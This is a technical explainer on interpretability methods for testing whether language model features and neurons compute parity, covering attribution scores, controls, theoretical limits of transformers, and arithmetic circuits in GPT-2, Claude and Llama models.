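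Such a feature can still rank first for "20", and for each of the other nine most likely tokens if they are numbers too. Dunefsky and colleagues found a real example, a transcoder feature that promotes all years about equally. A feature can also rank highly for "20" because it promotes numbers of about that size, or numbers that begin with a 2.

Researchers usually avoid this problem by ranking features by their effect on the difference between two outputs. Marks and colleagues compare two forms of the same verb, so the effect of any feature that promotes verbs in general cancels out. Circuit-tracer, Hanna and colleagues' software for making attribution graphs, can start a graph from a difference between logits as well as from single tokens.

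The difference has to match the behaviour under study. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) examines how an irrelevant number in a prompt shifts a model's answer towards that number. The study defines a measure of this shift, since accuracy would be the wrong measure, and checks that it tracks the model's behaviour before ranking any components.

### The even-minus-odd score

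A suitable measure for parity is the even-minus-odd score, which is a feature's average logit attribution to even-number tokens minus its average to odd-number tokens. A positive score means the feature pushes the output towards even numbers over odd ones, and a negative score means the reverse. Anything the feature adds equally to all numbers cancels out.

The following example uses three invented features and invented numbers. Each entry is the feature's logit attribution to one of five tokens.

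| Invented feature | "18" | "19" | "20" | "21" | "22" | Rank for "20" | Even-minus-odd score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number feature | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1st | 0 |
| Size feature | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2nd | 0 |
| Parity feature | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.8 | 3rd | 1.6 |

The parity feature averages 0.8 over the three even tokens and −0.8 over the two odd ones, so its even-minus-odd score is 1.6. It ranks first by this score but last in the ranking for "20".

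Suppose "20" and "21" would be equally likely without these features. With all three active, their logits rise by 5.8 and 4.7, so "20" becomes about three times as likely as "21". Removing the number feature, which ranks first for "20", leaves that ratio unchanged. Removing the parity feature makes "20" only about 0.6 times as likely as "21". The size feature ranks second for "20", even though on its own it would make "21" more likely than "20".

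The score measures only a feature's effect on the output, so Feature 399423 would have a positive score on odd start years under any of the four explanations of its preference for even numbers. Because the feature's decoder vectors are fixed, its score can shrink to zero on some prompts but can't change sign.

### Controls for size, last digits and chance

The even and odd tokens in the example both average 20. If we drop "18", the even tokens average 21, and the size feature's score rises from 0 to 0.5 although the feature has nothing to do with parity. The full range from 00 to 99 has a similar imbalance, since its even numbers average 49 and its odd numbers 50. Leaving out 99 fixes this for effects that rise or fall steadily with size. For effects that curve, it is safer to compare each even number with the average of its two odd neighbours.

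Features that affect numbers with particular last digits need a separate check. Goodfire's Feature 475549 promotes numbers ending in 2, which are all even, so it would have a positive score. A feature that promotes round numbers would too. Feature 456115 promotes numbers ending in 0 and 5 and suppresses those ending in 1, 4, 6 and 9, so its effects on even and odd numbers should roughly cancel.

One way to separate these cases is to score the feature on every split of the ten last digits into two groups of five. There are 252 ways to choose the first group, and the even digits are one of them. A feature that promotes only numbers ending in 2 gets the same score from each of the 126 splits that put 2 in the chosen group. A feature that promotes all even numbers equally and suppresses all odd ones gets its highest score from the even split alone.

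The choice of prompts matters as much as the choice of tokens. On the 1711 prompt, a feature that always favours even numbers and one that favours them only after odd years might both score 1.6. Over an equal mix of odd and even start years, the first still averages 1.6 but the second averages 0.8, so a single average would rank the less interesting feature higher. Reporting separate averages for odd and even start years avoids this.

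Averaging over many prompts also reduces the influence of chance effects in any one prompt. When Li and Subramani selected the top 10% of neurons for each example of a task, typically only about 4% of those neurons recurred in at least half the examples. They studied neurons, but report preliminary evidence that circuits made of features are no more consistent across examples. A ranking from a single prompt may therefore be a poor guide to the ranking for another.

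Finally, the top-ranked features should be compared with random ones. Goodfire's CLT has hundreds of thousands of features, so the highest even-minus-odd score would look impressive even if none of them tracked parity. For a fair comparison, the random features should be active on the same prompts as the top-ranked ones, come from the same layers, and have similar total effects on number tokens. Li and Subramani use this kind of control when they remove components, matching the random set to the selected one in number and type.

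### What attribution leaves out

Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph doesn't show why a model moves information from one position to another. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends at "Aunt". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" contributes to the prediction "Sally", but not that the model attended to it because it followed "Aunt". In the greater-than task, a graph can likewise show information about 1711 reaching the end of the sentence without explaining how the attention heads found the year. This doesn't matter for parity if the heads attend to odd and even years alike, which could be checked by examining the attention patterns separately.

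Inhibition is easy to miss because, by default, the graph shows only active features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for well-known names suppress a group of "can't answer" features, and the model then answers the question. The suppressed features are essential to the explanation but missing from the graph. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about known and unknown people. Similarly, odd start years could suppress a GPT-2 feature that promotes odd numbers. That would make even numbers more likely after 1711, but the graph would show no parity feature, and finding it would require a comparison with 1712.

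Interactions are a particular problem for the parity of a sum. Suppose a feature is active when the first of two numbers is odd. If the second number is even, the sum is odd, and the feature should promote odd answers. If the second number is odd, it should promote even answers. Its signed effect averaged over both cases is zero, even though the model can't get the right answer without it. Averaging over prompts is a useful control for a feature that promotes even years, but here it would remove the effect researchers are looking for, so they would have to average separately for each combination of odd and even inputs.

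Reconstruction error can also make the ranking incomplete. The largest CLTs that Ameisen and colleagues trained had a normalised error of about 11.5% on their 18-layer model and 21.7% on Haiku. Any information about parity in that error goes to the error nodes instead of the features. Error nodes also have edges to the output, so researchers can calculate an even-minus-odd score for them too. If that score is large compared with the features' scores, the ranking leaves out much of what makes the model prefer even numbers.

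## What a network must do to compute parity

A ranking can identify features that favour even numbers, but it doesn't show what a parity computation would look like if the model had one. Mathematics can partly show this. Some arrangements of units cannot compute parity whatever their weights, and others can do so only through intermediate results that a researcher could look for. Much depends on how many separate inputs determine the parity: one token for a year, two numbers for a sum, and every bit for a bit string.

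### Why a single unit cannot compute XOR

Take a unit that receives two bits, a and b, adds up what each contributes, and is active when the total exceeds a threshold. Its total, called the pre-activation, is

p(a, b) = f(a) + g(b) + constant,

where f and g can be any functions at all. The terms f(0), f(1), g(0) and g(1) each appear once in p(0, 1) + p(1, 0) and once in p(0, 0) + p(1, 1), so

p(0, 1) + p(1, 0) = p(0, 0) + p(1, 1).

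To compute XOR, a single threshold unit must be active on (0, 1) and (1, 0) and inactive on (0, 0) and (1, 1). Its weighted sums for the first two inputs would then both exceed the threshold, and those for the last two would not, so the first pair would have the larger total. But the two totals are equal whatever the weights are, so neither more training nor larger weights can produce such a unit.

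Ameisen and colleagues derive the same fact for CLT features and call it the parallelogram constraint. If a feature is active on the sums x + y and z + w, it must also be active on at least one of x + w and z + y. For example, a feature that is active on 3 + 4 and 6 + 5, which are both odd, must also be active on 3 + 5 or 6 + 4, which are both even. So no feature computed directly from two numbers can be active on every odd sum and no even ones.

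Two features can together compute whether the sum of two numbers is odd. One is active when the first number is odd and the second is even, and the other when the first is even and the second is odd. If both promote odd answers, the model doesn't need a separate feature for "odd sum", and a researcher who searched only for that feature would miss the computation. Ameisen and colleagues found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku for particular combinations of digits in addition problems.

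The constraint assumes that each number's contribution doesn't depend on the other number. That holds in an attribution graph, which freezes attention and normalisation, but in a real transformer both can change with the input, so one number can affect the other's contribution.

### Looking up the parity of a year

As in the greater-than task, GPT-2 splits "1711" into "17" and "11", and only "11" matters for parity. That token's embedding, the vector the model starts from, has 768 numbers. If the embeddings of odd numbers point further in some direction than those of even numbers, a single unit can determine parity by measuring how far the embedding points in that direction. The XOR proof doesn't apply here, because parity depends on only one token.

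Classifying two-digit tokens as odd or even doesn't require a rule about parity either. There are only 100 of them. If none of their embeddings is a weighted sum of the others, which is very likely for 100 vectors in 768 dimensions, then for any set of these tokens, even fifty chosen at random, some unit can separate that set from the rest. A unit that classifies all 100 tokens correctly may therefore contain only a memorised list.

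Such a lookup is enough to produce feature 399423's behavior on years, so failing to find intermediate features that feed into it would not be evidence against the parity explanation.

To find the parity of the sum of two numbers, each a single two-digit token, a large enough model could memorise an answer for each of the 10,000 possible pairs. It would need far less capacity to look up each number's parity separately and then apply XOR, which has only four cases. The second method would also give the right answer for pairs that never appeared in training.

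### Why partial views of a bit string do not help

With longer strings of bits, the useful measure is sensitivity, the number of positions at which flipping the bit changes the answer. Averaging over all strings of a given length gives the average sensitivity. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, compare several functions by this measure, including these:

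| Function | Average sensitivity, three bits | Average sensitivity, n bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The first bit | 1 | 1 |
| The majority of the bits | 1.5 | Grows like √n |
| Parity | 3 | n |

No function can score higher than parity. Whether a year is odd or even depends on only one token, so that task is more like the first row of the table.

The XOR proof extends to any number of bits. We label each string +1 if it has an even number of ones and −1 if it has an odd number. For any function of the string, we multiply its value on each string by that string's label and add up the results. If the function ignores at least one bit, the total is zero, because the strings form pairs that differ only in that bit and have the same value but opposite labels. The total is also zero for any weighted sum of such functions, even if each ignores a different bit. But a score that is positive on every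 string labeled +1 and negative on every string labeled −1 would have a total above zero. So the sign of a weighted sum of functions that each ignore at least one bit cannot give the parity of every string.

The classic way to compute parity uses a layer of threshold units. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) describes a feedforward network from 1986 in which one hidden unit is active if the string has at least one 1, another if it has at least two, and so on up to n, the length of the string. The output unit alternately adds and subtracts their values. The string 10110 has three ones, so the first three units are active and the output is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, meaning odd. Every hidden unit takes the whole string as input, but none of them alone distinguishes even from odd.

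Attention can also supply the missing step. In *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026) proved that one attention layer without an MLP can compute the parity of k bits with k heads, but not the parity of k + 1 bits. An attention head outputs a weighted average, which is one sum divided by another, and each term in those sums depends on at most one bit. Multiplying the combined output of k heads by their denominators gives a sum of products with k factors each. Each product depends on at most k bits, so with k + 1 bits at least one bit doesn't affect it, and the labelled total is zero again. The limit holds for any vector width and any arithmetic precision.

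For two bits, two heads are enough. Their construction makes the denominators depend on c, the number of ones. One set of values that works is as follows, with a positive sum meaning even:

| Number of ones, c | Head 1: 4 + 15/(c + 1) | Head 2: −35/(c + 2) | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 19 | −17.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 11.5 | −11.67 | −0.17 |
| 2 | 9 | −8.75 | 0.25 |

This network computes XOR without any intermediate feature because its attention weights change with the bits. An attribution graph leaves out this change, so a graph without intermediate features is evidence against a parity computation only if researchers have also checked the attention patterns.

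### What transformers can express

The number of heads in that construction grows with the string, whereas a real model has a fixed size and must handle inputs of many lengths. One of the first results on fixed-size transformers came from Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, which considered hard attention, where each head attends only to the highest-scoring position. Hahn proved that fixing a small share of the bits can control where every head attends, so that the output depends on only a limited number of the remaining bits, however long the string. Such a model must get parity wrong on long strings.

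Real models use soft attention, which spreads weight over many positions. For these models, Hahn showed that changing one bit changes the final activation by at most a constant divided by the length of the string. Changing one bit also flips the parity, so two long strings with opposite parity can produce nearly identical outputs, and the model's confidence falls towards chance as strings get longer. Its accuracy can still be perfect, because a model that gives the right answer a probability of 50.1% every time is always correct.

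Chiang and Cholak built a transformer that does this. It has two layers and works in three steps:

1. A head in the first layer attends equally to every position, which gives the number of ones, k, as a fraction of the length.
2. The first MLP marks the position whose number is k.
3. Two heads in the second layer, one favouring odd positions and the other even ones, determine whether the marked position is odd or even.

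The last step is another lookup. After counting the ones, the model reads the parity of the count from its positional encoding, the vector that represents each token's position. One component of this vector alternates between +1 and −1. The network was correct on all the strings tested, with lengths up to 1,000, but its confidence shrank as Hahn had predicted. Layer normalisation, which rescales each vector, could restore the confidence, but only without the small constant that practical implementations include for numerical stability.

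Their positional encoding also depends on the length of the whole string, which isn't available in advance to a model that reads from left to right. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (Kozachinskiy and Steifer, 2025) removed that dependence but needed a third layer, and every position still had to attend to the entire string. The most realistic construction so far, in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026), has four layers and is designed to work with soft attention and left-to-right reading, without layer normalisation.

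They also showed that a transformer needs at least two layers to compute parity on long strings, and that two are enough. The average sensitivity of a fixed one-layer transformer, even with an MLP, grows no faster than √n apart from logarithmic factors, while the parity of n bits has average sensitivity n. *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity* (Hsu, 2026) shows that if a single layer's output passes through a ratio of polynomials, the number of heads multiplied by the degree of those polynomials must be at least n/4 to compute parity.

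GPT-2 Small has twelve layers and uses soft attention, so none of these impossibility results rules out a circuit in it that computes the parity of bit strings. Even if weights for such a circuit exist, training may never produce them.

### What training finds

Chiang and Cholak trained transformers with the same number of layers and heads as their hand-built solution, but the models failed to learn parity under every setting they tried. To see why, they varied the one weight in that solution responsible for computing the fraction of ones. The loss, which measures the model's error, oscillated so rapidly around the weight's correct value that training, which follows the local slope of the loss, would have had little chance of reaching that value.

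Hahn and Rofin proved that in any transformer that computes a function as sensitive as parity, a tiny random change to the weights will substantially change the output on long enough strings. The correct solutions are isolated points in weight space, surrounded by networks that compute less sensitive functions. The theorem predicts no such fragility for functions such as majority, whose average sensitivity grows more slowly than the string length.

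Their experiments fit the theory. They trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits and measured sharpness, which is how much the output changes when they add a little noise to the weights. For parity, sharpness rose steadily with length. For the first bit, the majority and the mean, it was orders of magnitude lower and barely rose. These figures include only runs that learned the function, so transformers can learn parity on short strings. In the average of 39 successful runs on 25-bit strings, the loss dropped suddenly just as sharpness jumped.

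Hahn and Rofin created random functions of ten bits and trained transformers on 128 to 512 of the 1,024 possible strings. On average, the learned functions were less sensitive than the originals. When several functions fit the training data, the models tended to learn ones that depend less on individual bits. A model that has seen few examples of a parity task would probably also learn a shortcut, a simpler function that fits most of them.

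The theorem concerns very long strings and transformers in which, unlike in GPT-2, every position attends to the whole input. It describes the solutions, not how training proceeds. But it explains why the existence of a four-layer solution is weak evidence that an ordinary language model has learned one.

### Writing out the intermediate steps

The difficulty largely disappears if the model can write out intermediate results. For the string 10110, it could output the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on: 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. Each new value is the XOR of the previous value and the next bit, so each step depends on only two bits, however long the string is. This is the simplest case of state tracking, in which a model updates a small state with every token. When Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer to work this way, sharpness stayed low even at lengths of around 300.

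Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, studied a related problem in which only some of the bits count and the model has to discover which. They arranged the computation as a tree that combines the relevant bits in pairs, then combines the resulting parities in pairs, until one remains. They prove that learning from the final answer alone requires many steps when the gradients contain small, unfavourably chosen errors. If training also supplies the correct intermediate parities, one step is enough.

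In an experiment on 64-bit inputs, of which 32 bits counted toward the parity, a model trained only on final answers made no progress. A model given the correct earlier parities while learning each later one solved the task. When a model had to rely on its own earlier outputs, its errors accumulated and it failed, unless training included a check that held back later steps until the earlier ones were working.

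However, their model's MLP was a fixed function that already converted the average of two bits into their XOR, so training only had to find which positions to combine. The result shows that supervised steps make the decomposition learnable, but it doesn't show how a language model would learn XOR itself.

*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (May 2026) proves a learning guarantee for parity over the whole string when the model writes out its steps. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (May 2026) proves that staged training can move those steps inside the network. With this training, a transformer with log₂ k layers can learn the parity of k relevant bits, so five layers are enough for 32 bits. When a model writes its steps, the intermediate parities are in the text, and its internal features may only ever handle two bits at a time. Once a model has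 internalised the steps, researchers should look in successive layers for the parities of larger and larger groups of bits.

### Predictions for a real parity computation

In theory, a network needs an intermediate step to compute a parity that depends on several inputs. For 36 + 59, researchers should therefore find features for combinations, such as an even number followed by an odd one, or attention patterns that change with the numbers. The intermediate features might not look like parity features; the 1986 network, for example, used count thresholds. For a year held in one token, theory predicts no intermediate step.

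The result must also depend on every relevant input. In 36 + 59, changing 36 to 37 must reverse the computed parity, and so must changing 59 to 58. If the result consistently fails to respond to either number, that is enough to reject the claim that the network computes parity. With strings of n bits, researchers can flip each bit in turn and count how many flips change the result. The average of this count across strings, called the average sensitivity, is n for parity. A value closer to √n would suggest something more like a majority vote.

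Changes irrelevant to parity should not affect a parity feature. Replacing 36 with 56 doesn't change the parity of the sum, and a feature that looks up the parity of "11" should respond the same way to 1611 and 1811. This prediction applies only to inputs that have a parity. The phrase "pros and" has none, so the prediction doesn't restrict what a parity feature does there. Feature 399423 is active between opposites, which is good evidence that it isn't specific to numbers but doesn't rule out a parity lookup on years.

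Finally, a rule should give correct results on values that were absent from training. This test is of little use for two-digit tokens, since GPT-2's training data almost certainly included all 100 of them, but it works well for sums if researchers can withhold some pairs. It works even better for bit strings, because there are more than a million strings of twenty bits, and a model that trains on ten thousand of them and gets the rest right cannot have memorised the answers. Longer strings make the test harder, but a model that fails at forty bits may still compute parity at twenty, since the 1986 network handles only one length and small errors in a transformer's weights matter more as strings grow.

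## Mapping what arithmetic features respond to

A feature that computes the parity of a sum must respond correctly to every pair of numbers. When the numbers are small, an input sweep can cover all the pairs. Such sweeps have found many features and neurons that depend on last digits or remainders, including some that separate even results from odd ones. The studies reach different conclusions about whether these features and neurons are part of a general method of adding.

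### How to read an operand plot

An operand plot is a grid with one square for every pair of numbers a and b. The colour of each square shows how active a feature is just before the model answers a + b. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) plotted individual neurons this way in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. Ameisen and colleagues did the same for CLT features, using 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with both numbers between 0 and 99.

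The pattern depends on what the feature responds to:

| The feature is active when | Pattern in the plot | Active squares out of 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a is between 30 and 39 | One solid band | 1,000 |
| a ends in 6 | Ten thin stripes | 1,000 |
| a is even | Alternating stripes | 5,000 |
| One number ends in 6 and the other in 9 | A grid of separate points | 200 |
| a + b is between 88 and 96 | A diagonal band | 837 |
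| a + b is even | A checkerboard | 5,000 |

The sweep has to vary both a and b. If b stays at 59 while a changes, a feature for even values of a and a feature for odd sums produce the same alternating row.

An operand plot fully describes what activates a feature within the range of prompts it covers. Top-activating examples can mislead even when they are accurate. Anthropic's researchers found that a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 is also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. In one citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it was active just before the year 1995, which is 36 + 1959 because the journal's volume numbers count up from 1959. Someone who saw only passages like this would probably call it a citation feature. Automatic labels have the same weakness. Arora and colleagues found similar addition features in single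 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, but the neurons' automatic descriptions missed their dependence on the last digit.

The plot has the opposite blind spot, since nothing in a grid of sums suggests that the feature is also active in citations.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues combined operand plots with an attribution graph for the prompt "calc: 36+59=". In the graph, Claude 3.5 Haiku computes the last digit and the approximate size of the answer along separate pathways.

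In the last-digit pathway, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a lookup feature for that combination, which the researchers write as "_6 + _9". The lookup feature then activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The magnitude pathways use approximate values. One of them combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 and activates a feature for sums near 92. Neither sum feature is enough alone, but together they identify 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

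The lookup features are the intermediate step that the parallelogram constraint requires. They amount to a memorised addition table for single digits.

The researchers tested the graph by setting groups of features to the negative of their normal activation. Suppressing the feature for "ends in 6" shut down the last-digit pathway but left the magnitude pathways mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98, which is what it would get by using 9 + 9 for the last digit and keeping the original tens digit. Suppressing "ends in 9" should then give 92, because 6 + 6 is 12, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues therefore warn against overinterpreting the exact numbers.

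Suppressing the features for approximate size had the reverse effect, disrupting the magnitude pathways but not the last-digit pathway. Suppressing the "_6 + _9" lookup feature spread the model's predictions over a range of about five numbers. These experiments support the separation between the pathways well, but they kept attention patterns fixed and so leave out any effects that pass through attention.

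None of the pathways that Ameisen and colleagues describe is for parity. The answer is odd because 6 + 9 ends in 5. A model that has memorised the last digit of the sum for each of the 100 combinations of two last digits will get the parity of every sum right without representing parity as such. An intervention on a last-digit feature can therefore flip the parity of the answer, as it did when 95 became 98, even if no parity feature exists.

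To check whether the same arrangement holds for other sums, the researchers examined the direct connections between features that are active on at least ten of the 10,000 prompts. Most of these connections made sense given the two features' operand plots. Almost no feature represented the complete answer until the very last layers. One feature promoted "simple" numbers, such as small numbers, multiples of 100 and 360. This preference for round numbers could easily give the feature a positive even-minus-odd score.

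### Neurons as a bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues had reached similar conclusions by studying neurons without a CLT. They used Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J. The prompts were bare problems such as "226 − 68 =", covering all four arithmetic operations, and the analysis used numbers up to 300.

The researchers started with activation patching, replacing the output of one attention head or MLP at a time with its output on another problem, such as "21 + 17 =". Few attention heads mattered, and six were enough for addition in Llama 3 8B. The most general ones each copied information from one position, such as the first number, to the end of the prompt. The MLPs in the middle and later layers then produced the answer. When they kept this circuit and replaced all other activations with averages, the circuit retained 96% of the model's performance, measured by the logit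 of the correct answer.

Next, they patched one neuron at a time. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for accurate answers. Over 16 layers, this gave 3,200 neurons for each operation. Roughly 45% of an operation's important neurons were unique to it.

The researchers looked at operand plots and defined several types of heuristic, meaning a simple rule that narrows down the answer:

- **Range:** a number or the result lies in an interval, such as results from 150 to 180.
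- **Remainder:** a number or the result leaves a certain remainder when divided by 2, 3, 5 or another small number.
- **Digit pattern:** a number or the result has certain digits in certain places.
- **Identical numbers:** both inputs are the same.
- **Several results:** the answer is one of a few unrelated numbers (for division only).

A program then compared each neuron with each rule. If a rule applied to k prompts, the program took the k prompts on which the neuron scored highest and checked how many fitted the rule. An overlap of 60% counted as a match. For rules about the result, the score also included how much the neuron promoted the correct answer. By this standard, 91% of the neurons implemented at least one heuristic.

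But 60% is a weak standard for parity. The first number is even in half of all prompts, so a neuron unrelated to parity would still have an overlap of about 50%. For a rule about one particular last digit, the overlap expected by chance is only 10%. Suppose a neuron is strongly active when the first number ends in 2 or 4, and its other activations are unrelated to last digits. Its top half of prompts would include all of those cases, which make up 20% of all prompts. The other 30% would come from the remaining prompts, three in eight of which have an even first number. The overlap with "even" would be (20 + 11.25) / 50, or 62.5%. The neuron would count as a parity heuristic even though it responds to 6, 8 and 0 no differently from odd digits. It would fail the tests for "ends in 2" and "ends in 4", with an overlap of about 50% for each.

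Two ablation experiments support the heuristics more strongly than the labels do. In one, the researchers set every neuron of a given heuristic type to zero and tested prompts that did and did not fit the heuristic. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and fell more on the prompts that fitted. In the other, removing neurons whose heuristics applied to a given prompt reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons belonging to other heuristics. In Pythia, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer left accuracy near zero, both in the final model and earlier in training.

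The first result also indicates that any one rule matters little. Each neuron adds slightly to the logit of the correct answer, and the model gives that answer because many such contributions add up. The problems that Llama 3 8B got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than the ones it got right, but those neurons promoted the correct answer less.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or a memorised list of answers. Each of these neurons responds to many problems, whereas a memorised list would need a separate entry for each one. The neurons also have gaps, so they don't form an algorithm that works for every problem. For example, a neuron for even numbers may fail to respond to some of them. If computing parity requires a rule that holds for all inputs, such a neuron doesn't compute it, however useful it is to the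 model.

### The digit-by-digit account

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) argue that the process is more organised than this, because separate groups of neurons produce the units, tens and hundreds digits of the answer, even in models that output a three-digit number as one token.

They searched for these groups using three-digit sums in which no digit carries. A neuron belonged to the units group if its activation reliably distinguished units-digit problems, such as 7 + 1 and 1 + 2. They then swapped one group's activations between prompts. For example, 347 + 231 is 578 and 261 + 512 is 773. If the units group handles only the last digit, giving it the activations from the second sum should change the first answer to 573.

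This often worked. The table gives the share of addition prompts on which the answer changed to exactly the expected number:

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

The groups were not perfectly separate. In Llama 3 8B, swapping the units group raised the probability of the expected answer by 31 percentage points, but it also raised the probability of an answer with both the tens and the units swapped by 11 points. Together, the addition groups included about 60% of the MLP neurons in an average layer, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed.

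A further experiment used second sums whose units digits carry. Swapping the units group from 347 + 415 into 347 + 231 mostly favoured 572, which has the new last digit but no carry, over 582, which has both. Other parts of the model apparently handle carrying. Carrying doesn't affect parity, because the last digit of a sum never depends on a carry.

These results are compatible with a bag of heuristics. If the units group were a collection of rules about last digits, swapping the whole collection would change the last digit just as effectively. Baeumel and colleagues similarly suggest that many heuristics are fragments of digit circuits. For example, a neuron for results that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 5 is active when the last digit is 4 or 9, and a neuron for results from 900 to 999 depends on the hundreds digit. Their evidence comes from a small exploratory analysis of the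 most selective neurons, but the neurons they describe were usually in the expected group.

Neuron 136 in layer 19 of Llama 3 8B is selective for even results and belongs to the units group. If the result is 578, a rule about remainders after division by 5 narrows the last digit to 3 or 8, and a rule for even results then leaves only 8. A neuron that separates even from odd could implement one of several such rules that together determine a digit. Its operand plot would look the same if the model had a dedicated parity algorithm.

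A single neuron in Llama 3 could also detect even sums without the lookup step found in Haiku. The parallelogram constraint applies to units that add up their inputs, but neurons in Llama 3 are gated. Each one computes two weighted sums, passes one through an activation function that keeps its sign, and multiplies the results. If the first sum is positive when a is even and negative when a is odd, and the second does the same for b, the product is positive when a + b is even and negative when it is odd. A CLT feature doesn't multiply sums this way, so a CLT could represent this one neuron as several lookup features.

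### The same sums in words and code

A neuron might respond in a clear pattern to bare sums and in a different pattern to other inputs. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested this in three Llama models by presenting the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. They ranked neurons separately for each format, using attribution patching to choose candidates and activation patching to measure their effects exactly. The formats overlapped most when they kept the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. Removing the shared neurons sharply reduced performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

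They also looked for calculations that a model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. For multiplication it corrected 80–85%, and copying random neurons' activations corrected almost none. The experiment shows that the same neurons carry the answer in each format. It is weaker evidence that the neurons compute the answer in the same way, because activations copied from a successful run may already contain it.

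The neurons' roles were less stable than their importance. Naganna and colleagues applied the heuristic labels from Nikankin and colleagues separately in each format and grouped them into families, such as "result remainder" or "operand range". These figures are for Llama 3 8B:

| Operation | Same families in all three formats | Average overlap of families across the three formats |
| --- | --- | --- |
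| Addition | 53.9% | 0.75 |
| Subtraction | 23.5% | 0.62 |
| Multiplication | 20.1% | 0.65 |
| Division | 24.8% | 0.54 |
| Average | 30.6% | 0.64 |

Shuffling the labels gave only about 5% exact agreement for addition, so chance doesn't explain the consistency. But nearly half of the shared addition neurons, and most of those for the other operations, gained or lost at least one family when the format changed. The paper describes the computation as "largely form-invariant", which fits which neurons are used better than how they are labeled.

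Even these figures may overstate how stable a parity neuron would be. The families group all remainders together, so a neuron that separates even from odd results in symbols but tracks remainders after division by 5 in code would count as consistent. In symbolic addition, the program assigned 596 labels for the remainder of the result and 17 for the remainder of a single number. The published counts don't show how many of the 596 are for even or odd results.

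Much of this work uses Llama models, and results can differ in other families. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) found a set of directions in Google's Gemma 4 12B that control its answers to sums. The 11 directions that vary most regularly with the number recovered only 23% of the full set's effect, compared with 84% in Llama 3.1 8B. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) examines neurons that respond most to numbers of a certain size. Their responses to the same numbers in different formats had an average correlation of 0.59–0.70 in Llama, Phi and Mistral models, but between 0.01 and 0.64 in Qwen models. Randomly chosen neurons in the Llama, Phi and Mistral models had correlations of 0.30–0.51, so a moderate correlation alone means little.

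### A sweep to separate parity from contrast

In Goodfire's sweep for Feature 399423, parity changed from prompt to prompt while the possible contrast stayed the same. The top-activating examples had contrast but no numbers. A better sweep would vary parity and contrast independently.

The main prompts fall into four sets, one for each combination of an odd or even last complete number and text that does or doesn't set up a contrast. All of them can end in "17", so that GPT-2 has to supply two digits, as in the original task. The remaining prompts test number words and pairs without numbers.

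| Prompt type | Example | If the feature applies a parity rule | If it marks contrast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contrast, odd number | "The battle took place not in 1711 but in 17" | Active | Active |
| Contrast, even number | "The battle took place not in 1712 but in 17" | Inactive | Active |
| No contrast, odd number | "The ticket numbers were 1764, 1711, 17" | Active | Inactive |
| No contrast, even number | "The ticket numbers were 1764, 1712, 17" | Inactive | Inactive |
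| Odd number in words | "Not eleven but" | Active, if the rule covers words | Active |
| Even number in words | "Not twelve but" | Inactive | Active |
| Opposites without numbers | "The pros and" | No prediction | Active |
| Pairs that are not opposites | "The salt and" | No prediction | Weak or inactive |

Two differences summarise the four core sets. The parity difference is the feature's average activation after odd numbers minus its average after even numbers, with equal weight on prompts with and without contrast. The contrast difference is its average with contrast minus its average without, with equal weight on odd and even numbers. A feature that responds only to parity has no contrast difference, and one that responds only to contrast has no parity difference. If a feature is active only for odd numbers in a contrast, both differences are positive and neither label is right on its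 own, so researchers should also report the four averages separately.

Number words are worth including because models can represent numbers in a way that doesn't depend on how they are written. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found attention heads that turn an item in a sequence into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday", in several families of models, including GPT-2. In Pythia 1.4B, they identified features for the last digit of an item's position, so that "2", "32", "twelve" and "February" share a feature. A classifier trained only on numerals gave the correct last digit for 94 of 102 other items, including number words, months and letters. If Feature 399423 uses a general representation of odd numbers, it may respond to "eleven", "third" and "March" as well as to "11".

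The sweep should also rule out counting, another explanation that the same study suggests. The number after an odd number is always even, so a feature that helps with counting could promote even numbers after odd ones. Goodfire's Feature 475549, which is active mostly after years ending in 1 and promotes numbers ending in 2, looks very much like part of a counting mechanism. The ticket numbers should therefore be in random order, with a separate set of prompts in which the numbers go up by one. A counting feature would be much more active on the second set.

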